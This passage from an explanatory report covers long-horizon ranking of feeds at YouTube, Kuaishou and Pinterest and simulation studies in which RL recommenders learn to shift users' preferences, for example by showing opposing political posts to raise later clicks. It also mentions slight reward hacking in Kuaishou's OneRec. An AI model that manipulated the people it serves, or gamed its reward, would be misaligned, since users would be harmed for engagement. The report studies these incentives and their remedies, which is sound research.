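Participants in Sigerson's workshop largely agreed that reversals are rare, and thought that published work overstates how common they are because they make interesting stories. Researchers at Netflix compared the results of 200 A/B tests after two weeks and after two months, and found that 95% would have led to the same launch decision. Microsoft looked for an experiment whose result was statistically significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none.

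Sigerson and colleagues also collected long experiments whose effects changed over time. The table shows two that reversed, at Facebook and YouTube, after changes to the quality of what people saw, and one at Pinterest that shrank without reversing:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals in feed ranking | Views of posts up about 0.4% after 1 month | Lower overall activity after 2 years |
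| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time higher after 3 months |
| Pinterest added badges | DAU up 7% | DAU still up 2.5% after more than a year |

The Pinterest result is the closest to Facebook's experiment because a badge also prompts people to open the app. The badge's effect shrank by almost two-thirds but stayed positive, so prompting people more often doesn't always backfire. The results may differ because Pinterest added a prompt, while Facebook removed its least relevant ones.

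Effects can also grow without reversing. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave almost 35 million listeners of the online radio service Pandora different numbers of ads for 21 months. More ads led people to listen less, and the effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have found. The researchers suggest that people take time to notice a change in the number of ads, and that listening is a habit that weakens gradually. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to settle.

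However, the evidence that reversals are rare comes mostly from tests that ended too early to detect a slow one. A two-month test would have missed the reversal in the 90-day example above. Sigerson and colleagues add that platforms tend to stop experiments that look bad at the start, so few losing policies run long enough to recover. Facebook's experiment was unusual because the team kept it running while usage was down.

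Long-term effects are also hard to learn from ordinary logs. Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to Pandora's data without using the random assignment, and some of the results wrongly suggested that more ads would lead fewer people to buy ad-free subscriptions. The experiment showed that more ads led more people to buy them. Even a real link between early and late use can disappear once a system exploits it. One workshop participant described a platform that finds that people active after 7 days are also active after 60, and so starts sending everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as well.

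### Whether more usage means users are better off

Meta's analysts reported that both satisfaction and usage had risen. They had expected satisfied people to use Facebook more. That is plausible, but people can also use an app more for other reasons. Massachusetts alleged in its 2023 *Complaint and Jury Demand* against Meta that the company's own 2019 research had found young people overloaded by Instagram notifications but still reopening the app day and night. If the allegation is correct, usage can rise while the experience gets worse. Massachusetts later settled with Meta, as the state's Attorney General announced in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta That Requires Design Changes*.

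The value of the satisfaction result depends on what Facebook asked. Suppose a person would rate two of their ten daily notifications 5 and the other eight 3, for an average of 3.4. If Facebook sends only the best two, the average rises to 5, even if the person's opinion of Facebook hasn't changed. A better test would ask both groups the same question about Facebook as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues found that answers to such questions rarely change enough to measure. When Facebook rebuilt its feed ranking around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. A large improvement from fewer notifications would therefore be unusual, but the passages quoted from Meta's post give no figure.

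The rise in unprompted visits may mean that people valued what they found, since visiting without a notification looks more like a free choice than responding to one. But it may also reflect a strong habit, which can bring back even people who would like to visit less. Usage measures can't distinguish between these explanations.

People in the experiment got fewer interruptions, which many of them probably welcomed regardless of how much they used Facebook. But a company that measures success by usage has a reason to cut notifications only until further cuts would reduce usage over the year. If visits peak at three notifications a day, it will send three, even to people who would prefer one.

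## YouTube, Kuaishou and Pinterest rank feeds for later behaviour

A feed always has to show something, so one ranked for immediate engagement does harm through what it shows rather than how often it interrupts. YouTube, Kuaishou and Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, have published methods for ranking feeds by what users do later. Some of these methods use RL, but not all of the RL systems plan ahead.

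### What a short-sighted feed misses

Suppose a music fan opens YouTube, which has three videos to rank. The numbers are invented.

| Video | Chance of a click | Average viewing after a click | Expected viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title about a famous guitarist | 12% | 20 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| New song by a favourite band | 9% | 180 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| First lesson on the bass guitar | 3% | 240 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

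Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, although most people who open it soon leave. Exaggerated titles attract more clicks, so creators who use them reach more people, and the feed fills with clickbait. In 2012, YouTube began to favour watch time over clicks, which would put the song first in this example. But watch time favours long videos, and it is still an immediate response.

The bass lesson ranks below the song on both measures. If it started a hobby, the user might come back for lessons for months, but neither measure would include those visits. A myopic feed also tends to repeat itself, because another song by the same band is usually the safest guess, even if the user is slowly tiring of the band. Since the feed learns only from responses to what it shows, it may never detect that the user would have enjoyed the lessons. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a method for recovering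 such hidden interests at Kuaishou. The method raised daily active users by 0.069% in a live test.

### How YouTube learned from its old recommendations

YouTube uses several models to pick candidate videos from a collection of many millions, and a separate model to rank the candidates. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described an RL model that picks candidates. It uses REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of every action:

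change in policy ∝ R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy recommends video a to a user in state s, and R is the discounted reward that followed. The last term is the change to the network's settings that makes the recommendation more likely. If people who click on the song go on to watch for an hour, the policy will recommend it more often in similar states. YouTube added up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, and videos that users didn't click earned nothing.

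Training is difficult because the logged recommendations came from older systems. In an example from Chen and colleagues, ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system chose the worst item 18% of the time and the best 2%. A policy trained on this log without correction would choose the best item 4.5% of the time and the items worth 5 and 6 points 13.6% each. It would favour items partly because the old system had shown them often.

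The *off-policy correction* multiplies each logged example by

weight = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where β is the probability that the old systems would have made the same recommendation. If the new policy would show a video 20% of the time and the old systems showed it 2% of the time, each example counts ten times. In the simulation, the corrected policy learned to choose the best item every time. YouTube had not recorded the old probabilities, so it trained a second part of the network to estimate them.

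A complete correction would also multiply the weight by a similar ratio for every later recommendation. Multiplying so many ratios can produce enormous weights, as it did when LinkedIn tried to evaluate a week of notification decisions from a log. YouTube used only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20. When the team raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. Using only the current ratio limits how well the system plans, because the reward credited to a video still depends on what the old systems recommended next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) develops a correction that multiplies the ratios over several steps.

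YouTube made a second correction because it shows many videos at once. Ordinary REINFORCE keeps raising the probability of the best video even when that video is almost certain to appear on the page, which leaves little room for other good ones. The *top-K* correction multiplies each update by

K × (1 − π(a | s))^(K − 1)

where K is the number of videos the system draws. With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video the policy hardly ever picks, 0.56 for one it picks 20% of the time, and almost zero at 50%. In a simulation with one item worth 10 points, one worth 9 and eight worth 1, the ordinary method put nearly all its probability on the best item. With K = 2, the corrected method split its probability roughly 60 to 40 between the two good ones, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

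YouTube tested these changes on live users, along with a policy that chose some videos at random so the system could learn about rarely shown ones.

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some random choices | +0.07% | not reported |
| Off-policy correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The gains can't simply be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. With the off-policy correction, the share of candidates from outside the videos the old system chose most often nearly tripled, so the feed became less likely to recommend videos merely because it had done so before. People viewed more videos, but total watch time did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues took the rise in views as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more, though people may just have spent less time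 on each video.

Both groups in each of these tests had the same reward and therefore the same horizon, so the results measure the value of the corrections and don't show that planning ahead helped.

### SlateQ and the value of a list

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of the time horizon more directly on YouTube's homepage. They aimed to estimate the long-term value of a whole list of videos, or *slate*. Choosing 10 videos from 300 candidates gives more than 10¹⁸ possible lists, even ignoring order, so a system can't feasibly learn each list's value separately.

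Their method, SlateQ, needs two assumptions. The user clicks on at most one video before the system makes its next decision, and only that video affects the reward and the user's next state. The value of a list A is then an average of the values of its videos, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one:

Q(s, A) = sum of P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value of video i if the user clicks on it. It includes the engagement with that video and the discounted value of later lists. The system has to learn only one value per video, and it can take the click probabilities from YouTube's existing model.

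Suppose the misleading video leads to 2 minutes of viewing in the long run, the song to 20 and the bass lesson to 60. The videos have appeal scores of 12, 9 and 3, and leaving without a click has a score of 79 and no value. The chance that a viewer makes a given choice is its score divided by the total score of the available choices.

| List of two | Chance of any click | Long-term value in minutes |
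|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and song | 21% | 0.12 × 2 + 0.09 × 20 = 2.04 |
| Song and bass lesson | 13% | 0.099 × 20 + 0.033 × 60 = 3.96 |

The second list gets fewer clicks but has almost twice the value. Clickbait does harm here by drawing clicks away from better videos. In the live system, YouTube used a quick approximation that ranked videos by their appeal multiplied by their long-term value.

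A homepage visit can come minutes or days after the previous one, so Ie and colleagues discounted later engagement by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions. They counted engagement over a limited number of days but did not disclose the limit. The existing system used the same inputs and network design but ranked videos by immediate engagement. Over a three-week test, the long-term version consistently increased engagement time per session by a statistically significant amount.

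The SlateQ test is better evidence for planning ahead than the REINFORCE tests, because the main change was from immediate to long-term engagement. It doesn't show whether people returned more often after the three weeks or liked the recommendations more. The second assumption also leaves out harm from videos that users see but don't open. If a page full of misleading thumbnails makes someone trust YouTube less, SlateQ doesn't attribute that to the thumbnails.

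### Kuaishou rewards a quick return

Kuaishou used a more direct measure of later behaviour, the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to shorten that time. They chose RL because no single video is clearly responsible for a user's return, so a model that scores each video separately has no obvious outcome to learn from.

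Whenever the app requests more videos, Kuaishou's policy sets eight weights between 0 and 4. For each video, the system multiplies these weights by predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments, then adds up the results. It shows the six videos with the highest scores. The policy can set different weights for each user and request, whereas people at X set such weights by hand and apply the same ones to everyone.

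The system tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time until the user returns after the current session, T₂ the time until they return after the next one, and so on. Kuaishou set γ to 0.95 per session and did not discount within a session, since a long session would otherwise make the eventual return count for very little. A return 14 sessions ahead counts about half as much as the next one. That is two weeks for someone who opens Kuaishou once a day but only two days for someone who opens it seven times a day.

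Return times are a noisy signal because they also depend on weekends, news and the user's habits. Cai and colleagues divided each one by a prediction of how long the user would stay away, so that a regular user's usual quick return didn't count as a success for the feed. They trained separate policies for more and less active users. Because a return may come hours or days after a decision, they also rewarded immediate watch time and interactions.

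In a simulator built from Kuaishou's data, users returned after an average of 2.001 days when a simple version of the method used γ = 0, and after 1.961 days when it used γ = 0.9. The version with γ = 0 already took the next return into account, so the 2% improvement came from counting later returns as well. The full method reduced the average to 1.892 days.

Kuaishou then compared the full method on live users with a standard search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, the differences were:

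| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Users returning the next day | +0.053% |
| Users returning on day 7 | +0.063% |

If an app has 400 million daily users, as Kuaishou has reported more recently, a 0.2% rise means 800,000 more people each day. Cai and colleagues did not explain why the gains grew slowly for 80 days and then jumped. The live test changed both the learning method and the objective, so it doesn't show how much the longer horizon contributed. Kuaishou launched the system for all users.

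The reward is higher when people return sooner, whatever the reason. They might have found better videos, or the feed might have strengthened a habit or changed what they wanted.

Kuaishou has since tried RL on the longer relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method designed first to raise revenue from live streams. In a two-month test on the short-video feed at the end of 2024, the method increased daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

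### Reinforcement learning without a long horizon

Kuaishou's newer system, OneRec, generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains that each video has a code made of three numbers, and similar videos have similar codes. The model first learns to predict the codes of videos that the older system showed. Copying that system could never produce much better recommendations, so Kuaishou then trains the model with reinforcement learning.

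OneRec generates 512 possible videos for each user in a 1% sample. A second model gives each video a score that combines predicted viewing, likes, comments and other reactions. Training makes OneRec more likely to generate videos with above-average scores and less likely to generate those with below-average scores. The reward for each video doesn't include anything the user does after later recommendations, so this is reinforcement learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.

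Adding this RL stage increased time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a simpler version of the app. The full OneRec system, which also used the scoring model to make the final selection, increased time in the app by 0.54% and 1.24% over the older system. A seven-day retention measure rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. By mid-2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests.

The scoring model was also a weak point. In one experiment, Kuaishou used only the predicted chance of viewing as the reward. A change to the training method raised this prediction by 5.6%, but time in the app rose by only about 0.04%, which the engineers attributed partly to slight reward hacking. Without extra filters, OneRec showed more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and cut up other people's videos. Kuaishou kept the same horizon but lowered the reward for these videos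 once they exceeded a set share, and their exposure fell by 9.59% with no loss of viewing time.

Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) described a reward based on users' actual viewing. The system compares each viewing time with the user's own viewing of videos of similar length, which keeps long videos from scoring higher just for being long. Videos in the top quarter get a reward of +1, those the user marks as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. In a week-long test against the first OneRec, time in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, and seven-day retention rose by 0.069% and 0.034% respectively.

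Kuaishou's engineers acknowledged that this system still relied on rules linking short-term behaviour to long-term value, rather than optimising long-term value directly. When it handled every request for a group of users, views of new videos with little data fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The clustering of recommendations increased by 11.7% and 7.9% respectively. People watched more that week, but the feed showed them fewer of the unfamiliar videos that might have revealed new interests.

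Supervised methods can produce similar gains in retention without RL. *SWIM* (2026) describes a Kuaishou model that learns from whole sessions to choose the best of about 70 possible lists. In a seven-day test, it raised time in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048%. The baselines differ, so these results don't show whether supervised learning or RL works better.

### Pinterest predicts the rest of the session

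Pinterest chose supervised learning partly because RL is hard to run across several products. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) point out that RL needs a lot of data, has to choose among huge numbers of items, and depends on rewards that may suit the home feed but not search or notifications. Their method adds predictions of later behaviour to an ordinary ranking model.

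They first looked for behaviour that came before a lasting increase in activity. Among people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% used it on at least three days in each of the next two. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, a model based on a single day's behaviour could tell them apart 65 to 70% of the time.

When the team measured clicks per Pin seen and compared them with the user's own recent average, more clicking went with a lower chance of lasting activity. Total clicks had at first seemed to be a good sign, but people who click more often have usually seen more Pins. Saving Pins and exploring from one related Pin to the next remained good signs, and so was exploring several subjects in depth. Looking briefly at many subjects was a bad sign.

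The main new reward counts saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, discounted by a factor γ for each further Pin. Suppose a user opens a Pin of a kitchen, saves the second Pin they see afterwards and downloads the fourth. With γ = 0.9 and one point per action, the kitchen Pin gets 0.9 + 0.9³ = 1.63. RL uses the same sum, but Pinterest calculates it from what users did and trains a model to predict it. The ranking score combines this prediction with predictions of immediate responses, using weights that engineers tune separately.

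The method avoids both the Bellman equation and REINFORCE's adjustments for old policies, but it doesn't estimate how a Pin changes what a user does later. Someone planning a new kitchen may save a dozen Pins whichever one the feed shows first. Differences in how keen users are matter less than they did for Instagram's digests, because the model ranks Pins for one user at a time.

Pinterest added two further signals. One guards against clickbait by penalising Pins that people are likely to open and close almost at once without doing anything useful afterwards. The other counts engagement with subjects unlike any of the user's known interests. Training gives these examples double weight, so the model learns to find new interests as well as repeat old ones.

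Each home feed test ran on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. A "successful session" includes at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

| Addition to the home feed | Successful sessions | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | Time in the app +0.10% |
| Penalty for very brief views | +0.16% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| New interests | +0.10% | Saves +0.42% |

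The first version of the penalty counted any view shorter than one second that led to no further action. Overall results on the home feed improved, but a longer measurement showed that less active users, who are the most likely to leave a platform, were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. Pinterest shortened the cut-off for these users to half a second, and the trend became positive.

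Wang and colleagues also used later engagement to rank notifications, which increased successful sessions by 0.14% and weekly active users by about 0.11%. The results show that predictions of later behaviour can improve on immediate predictions alone. Wang and colleagues did not test their method against RL, so the results do not show that it does better than a system that plans.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier Pinterest model that predicts whether users will return to a Pin they have saved, either on the same day or within seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42%, and the gains were larger over seven days than on the same day.

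### How far ahead feeds look

The word "reinforcement" in a system's description says little about its horizon, as a comparison of what each company counted in training makes clear.

| System | Learning method | What training counts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube REINFORCE | RL | Clicks, viewing and other activity | 4 to 10 hours |
| YouTube SlateQ | RL | Engagement | An undisclosed number of days |
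| Kuaishou return-time policy | RL | Time until the user returns | Half weight after about 14 sessions |
| Kuaishou OneRec and OneRec-V2 | RL | Predicted reactions or actual viewing | One video |
| Pinterest later engagement | Supervised | Saves, downloads and screenshots | The rest of the session |
| Pinterest revisits | Supervised | Return to a saved Pin | Up to 7 days |

These publications don't show that long-horizon RL is widespread in feeds. YouTube and Kuaishou have put RL policies that count later rewards into regular use, but YouTube's REINFORCE model counted rewards only hours ahead and was one of many sources of candidates. Kuaishou's more recent OneRec systems use RL with a shorter horizon than its 2023 policy. Pinterest deliberately avoided policy-gradient training, and X's published feed model predicts immediate reactions. In 2019, Ie and colleagues wrote that most practical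 recommenders were myopic, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues still described RL as difficult to deploy. Companies may use systems they haven't described, so long-horizon RL could be more common than these publications show.

Even the longest of the disclosed horizons might be too short to capture changes as slow as those in Facebook's notification experiment. In the previous section's hypothetical example, a system would accept an early loss of visits only if its daily discount factor was above about 0.989. Kuaishou's return-time policy has a daily factor of 0.95 for someone who opens the app once a day, and about 0.86 for someone who opens it three times a day. If a better feed took months to bring people back, the policy would learn to avoid it.

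## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A longer horizon would let a feed be optimized for benefits that take months to appear, but it would also create an incentive to change users. If today's content affects what a user clicks tomorrow, a system that counts tomorrow's clicks may get more clicks by changing the user's preferences than by serving the existing ones. Systems that count only immediate clicks lack this incentive. Researchers have studied it in simulations, where they can see a user's preferences directly and test several feeds on the same user.

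### When changing the user pays

Suppose a feed shows one item a day and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Item A gets 0.5 clicks a day on average and leaves the user unchanged. Item B gets only 0.3 clicks on the first day, but it changes the user's tastes so that the feed can get 0.8 clicks on every later day. The two choices are worth

Q(A) = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

Q(B) = 0.3 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ)

| γ | Item A | Item B |
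|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The system chooses B once γ exceeds 0.4, because B gets 0.2 fewer clicks on the first day and 0.3 more on each day after that. In general, if a change loses c clicks today and gains g clicks a day from tomorrow, the system chooses it when γ > c / (c + g). If B raised later clicks only from 0.5 to 0.51 a day, γ would have to exceed 0.95.

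In this calculation, B could be the bass lesson from the previous section, which starts a hobby the user is glad to have found, or it could be the first of many gambling clips the user later wishes they had never seen. If the lesson and the clip lead to the same clicks, they earn the same reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the best achievable long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. They argue that RL recommenders fit this description because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment, including wants the recommender has created.

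In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one he sees gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives it +100. By the third, its total reward is positive. Bob originally wanted the system never to show him such material, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

A longer horizon can also remove a reason to influence someone. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who clicks on clickbait and then loses trust in the recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step keeps choosing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because the lost trust reduces later clicks. Lengthening the horizon therefore discourages influence that eventually reduces engagement, but encourages influence that eventually increases it.

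### Thirty political posts

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a standard RL method would find and use an opportunity for "user tampering", their term for changing a user's opinions or preferences through recommendations to get more engagement later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's system recommends 30 posts to a simulated user, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users are strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right or strong right. A strong left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, their chance of clicking left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users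 react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change. These reactions are loosely based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

The system learned action values by Q-learning, as Facebook's deep Q-network did, but without a neural network. Its only inputs were how many posts it had recommended from each source and how many the user had clicked. With γ = 0.999, a click on the last post counted 97% as much as a click on the first.

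For left-wing users, the system learned a three-stage strategy. It first recommended centrist and left-wing posts, for roughly a quarter of the sequence, which revealed the user's leanings. It then recommended mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the users were by then more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it mostly showed centrists what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with users whose starting preferences did not appear in training.

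This strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.2, an invented figure. Four such posts raise the chance from 40% to the 75% limit. Showing them first and then 26 left-wing posts yields 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 expected clicks, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 from showing only left-wing posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then showed only the source with the best click rate. It scored about as well as the learned policy, which they took as evidence that a system could do well without tampering. But about three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side. With the same invented factor, three such posts would raise the chance of a click from 40% to 69%, so the alternative may have done well partly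 because it polarised users by accident.

Kasirzadeh and Evans separate accidental influence from tampering by asking what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. In that case, showing a run of right-wing posts to a user already identified as left-wing would serve no purpose, so the learned policy makes sense only because the posts change the user.

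### Measuring the shift before launch

In this simulation, the researchers knew exactly how each post changed each user, but a platform would have to work that out from its logs. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this before launching a new system, and a way to train the system to change users less.

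In the simulation, each user's preferences were a direction on a circle. All users started near 130°. If their preferences moved to around 80° or 270°, their choices became less random, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Based on a model from economics, the simulation also made users drift towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. A recommender trained with RL moved users' preferences strongly away from where they had started and gathered them in one region. A myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less.

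Engagement can be high because a feed satisfies people's existing preferences or because it has changed them. Carroll's team therefore scored the items that users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The last was a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender. The team trained the "penalised" systems on the sum of all three scores instead of the first alone.

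| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL produced 31% more engagement than the myopic system, but users got nothing of value from what they chose, judged by their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this second result, but engagement was 30% lower than under ordinary RL and 8% lower than under the myopic system, a loss that Carroll and colleagues called slight. A company that adopted RL to increase engagement would lose the whole gain by adding the penalty.

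The team calculated these scores from the simulated users' true preferences. To imitate a real platform, they also logged 10,000 histories of ten choices each, trained a neural network on 7,500 of them to infer preferences from what users chose, and used the rest to check its accuracy. Scores based on the network's estimates ranked the ordinary and penalised RL systems in the right order but understated the harm from ordinary RL, giving it a combined score of 8.91 instead of 6.33. A penalised system trained only on users simulated by the network scored 15.52 with the original simulated users, close to the 16.05 for one trained on them directly.

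The method relies on an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. A platform could check the network's predictions of those choices, but not the preferences the network inferred.

### How selection can undo short-sightedness

Setting γ to 0 removes a system's reward for future clicks, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that the way people choose between trained systems can bring back its incentive to change users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, for example by changing who uses a platform or what those users like.

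They began with a game in which a system plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. A myopic system should therefore defect every time, and systems that trained alone with γ = 0 almost always did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When the population was large and the replacements frequent, the systems often learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0 and the rewards were the same. Selection favoured systems whose rewards were higher because they had cooperated earlier.

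Even without selection, γ = 0 did not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point, Q-learning settled on cooperating most of the time. Because the system usually repeated its last move, most cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned a reward of 0, while most defections followed defection and earned −0.5. Q-learning attributed this difference in reward to the current move, although the previous move had caused it.

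The team then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. They used supervised learning to train a small neural network to predict which article a reader would choose. Each time the network put an article at the top, the type of reader who saw it became more interested in its subject, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. The team trained 20 such networks and compared the results with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate networks every ten steps.

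With selection, the networks became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up nearly the whole audience. Among networks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused larger shifts than equally accurate ones trained without it. The networks themselves used neither reinforcement learning nor a long horizon.

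Platforms also choose between trained systems, usually by A/B test. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Suppose a team compares two myopic models. One correctly shows item A, while the other shows B because a chance error in training made it overestimate B's immediate appeal. After one day the first model leads by 0.5 total clicks to 0.3. After two days the second leads by 1.1 to 1.0, and over two weeks it averages 0.76 clicks a day against 0.5. The team would launch the second model without anyone intending to change users.

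Selection by A/B test is probably much weaker than selection was in the simulation. A company compares a few versions at a time, whereas the cooperative strategy spread in the game only with large populations and frequent replacement. But A/B tests add up results over weeks, and the length of that period also matters. When Krueger's team used a different selection method, systems learned to cooperate if the method counted several rounds of reward, but not if it counted only one.

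The researchers proposed *context swapping*, in which systems constantly trade places so that none of them benefits from the changes it has made. In an A/B test, this would mean randomly reassigning users every day. Both models would then receive users whom B had changed, and B's poor first-day results would count against it. However, such a test would also miss slow benefits like those in Facebook's year-long notification experiment. Context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the game but made no significant difference to the shifts on the simulated news site.

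### Would a real feed do this?

All of these researchers designed simulated users who could be changed. Krueger's team wrote the shifts into the news site's rules, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had chosen a setting in which RL would manipulate users. The simulations are therefore evidence that ordinary training can find a way to change users that increases reward, if one exists. They don't measure how easily real people change or whether the changes that increase engagement are harmful.

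Newer simulators use data from real apps but aren't necessarily better at showing whether a recommender would learn to change its users. Several studies use KuaiSim, which its developers built from Kuaishou data. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes a version in which users get bored with repetitive content and leave early. This models fatigue, not a lasting change in what users want. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that simulated clicks in KuaiSim varied little from one user to another, although likes depended more on the user's preferences. If clicks hardly depend on who the user is, a system that learns from clicks has little to gain by changing the user, so finding no manipulation in such a simulator would be weak evidence that the system wouldn't manipulate real people.

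The horizons in deployed systems are also short. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted rewards for only 4 to 10 hours, and the horizons in recent simulations aren't much longer. The KuaiSim study with bored users allows at most 20 interactions per session, and *RecoMind* (2025), a method for moving large platforms from supervised learning to RL, optimises satisfaction within a session.

A short horizon gives users less protection when changing them increases clicks quickly. For someone who opens the app once a day, Kuaishou's return-time policy has a daily discount factor of 0.95. It would easily favour item B, but not if B raised later clicks by only 0.01 a day. The whole strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation took 30 posts, and a user of a short-video app could watch that many in one sitting. People's politics probably wouldn't change that fast, but their mood or their craving for more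 of the same might.

Another objection is that ordinary click predictors change people too. The myopic system in Carroll's simulation and the networks on Krueger's news site before any selection both did. A predictor that keeps showing football to someone with a mild interest in it may turn them into a fan, even though training doesn't reward it for doing so. The harm to the user could be as great as if the system had planned the change.

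The two kinds of system are likely to change users in different ways. A click predictor shows people what they are already likely to click, so it tends to strengthen existing tastes. A system trained to earn long-term reward may show people things they dislike, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's did, if doing so earns more reward later. As it gets better at planning, it should find more ways to do this, whereas a better click predictor only predicts the next response more accurately.

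### What the remedies give up

The most direct remedy is to keep the system myopic. With γ = 0, the feed shows item A whether B is a bass lesson or a gambling clip, so the user develops neither the hobby nor the compulsion. The platform also loses the benefits of foresight, such as avoiding clickbait. Teams would still have to check that their A/B tests didn't restore the incentive to change users.

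A narrower approach lets the system plan but ignores any reward it gets by changing preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call preferences a "delicate" part of the world, because manipulating them can easily do harm and it is hard to say which ones a system should encourage. During training, the system calculates later rewards as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action. In the example, B then earns 0.3 clicks every day instead of rising to 0.8 from the second day on, so the system chooses A at any γ. If the user takes up the bass for some other reason, the feed can still start recommending lessons.

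Farquhar's team tried this on Krueger's simulated news site, removing the system's incentive to change readers' interests but letting it try to change their loyalty to the site. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is mostly harmless, which the team says is hard to prove.

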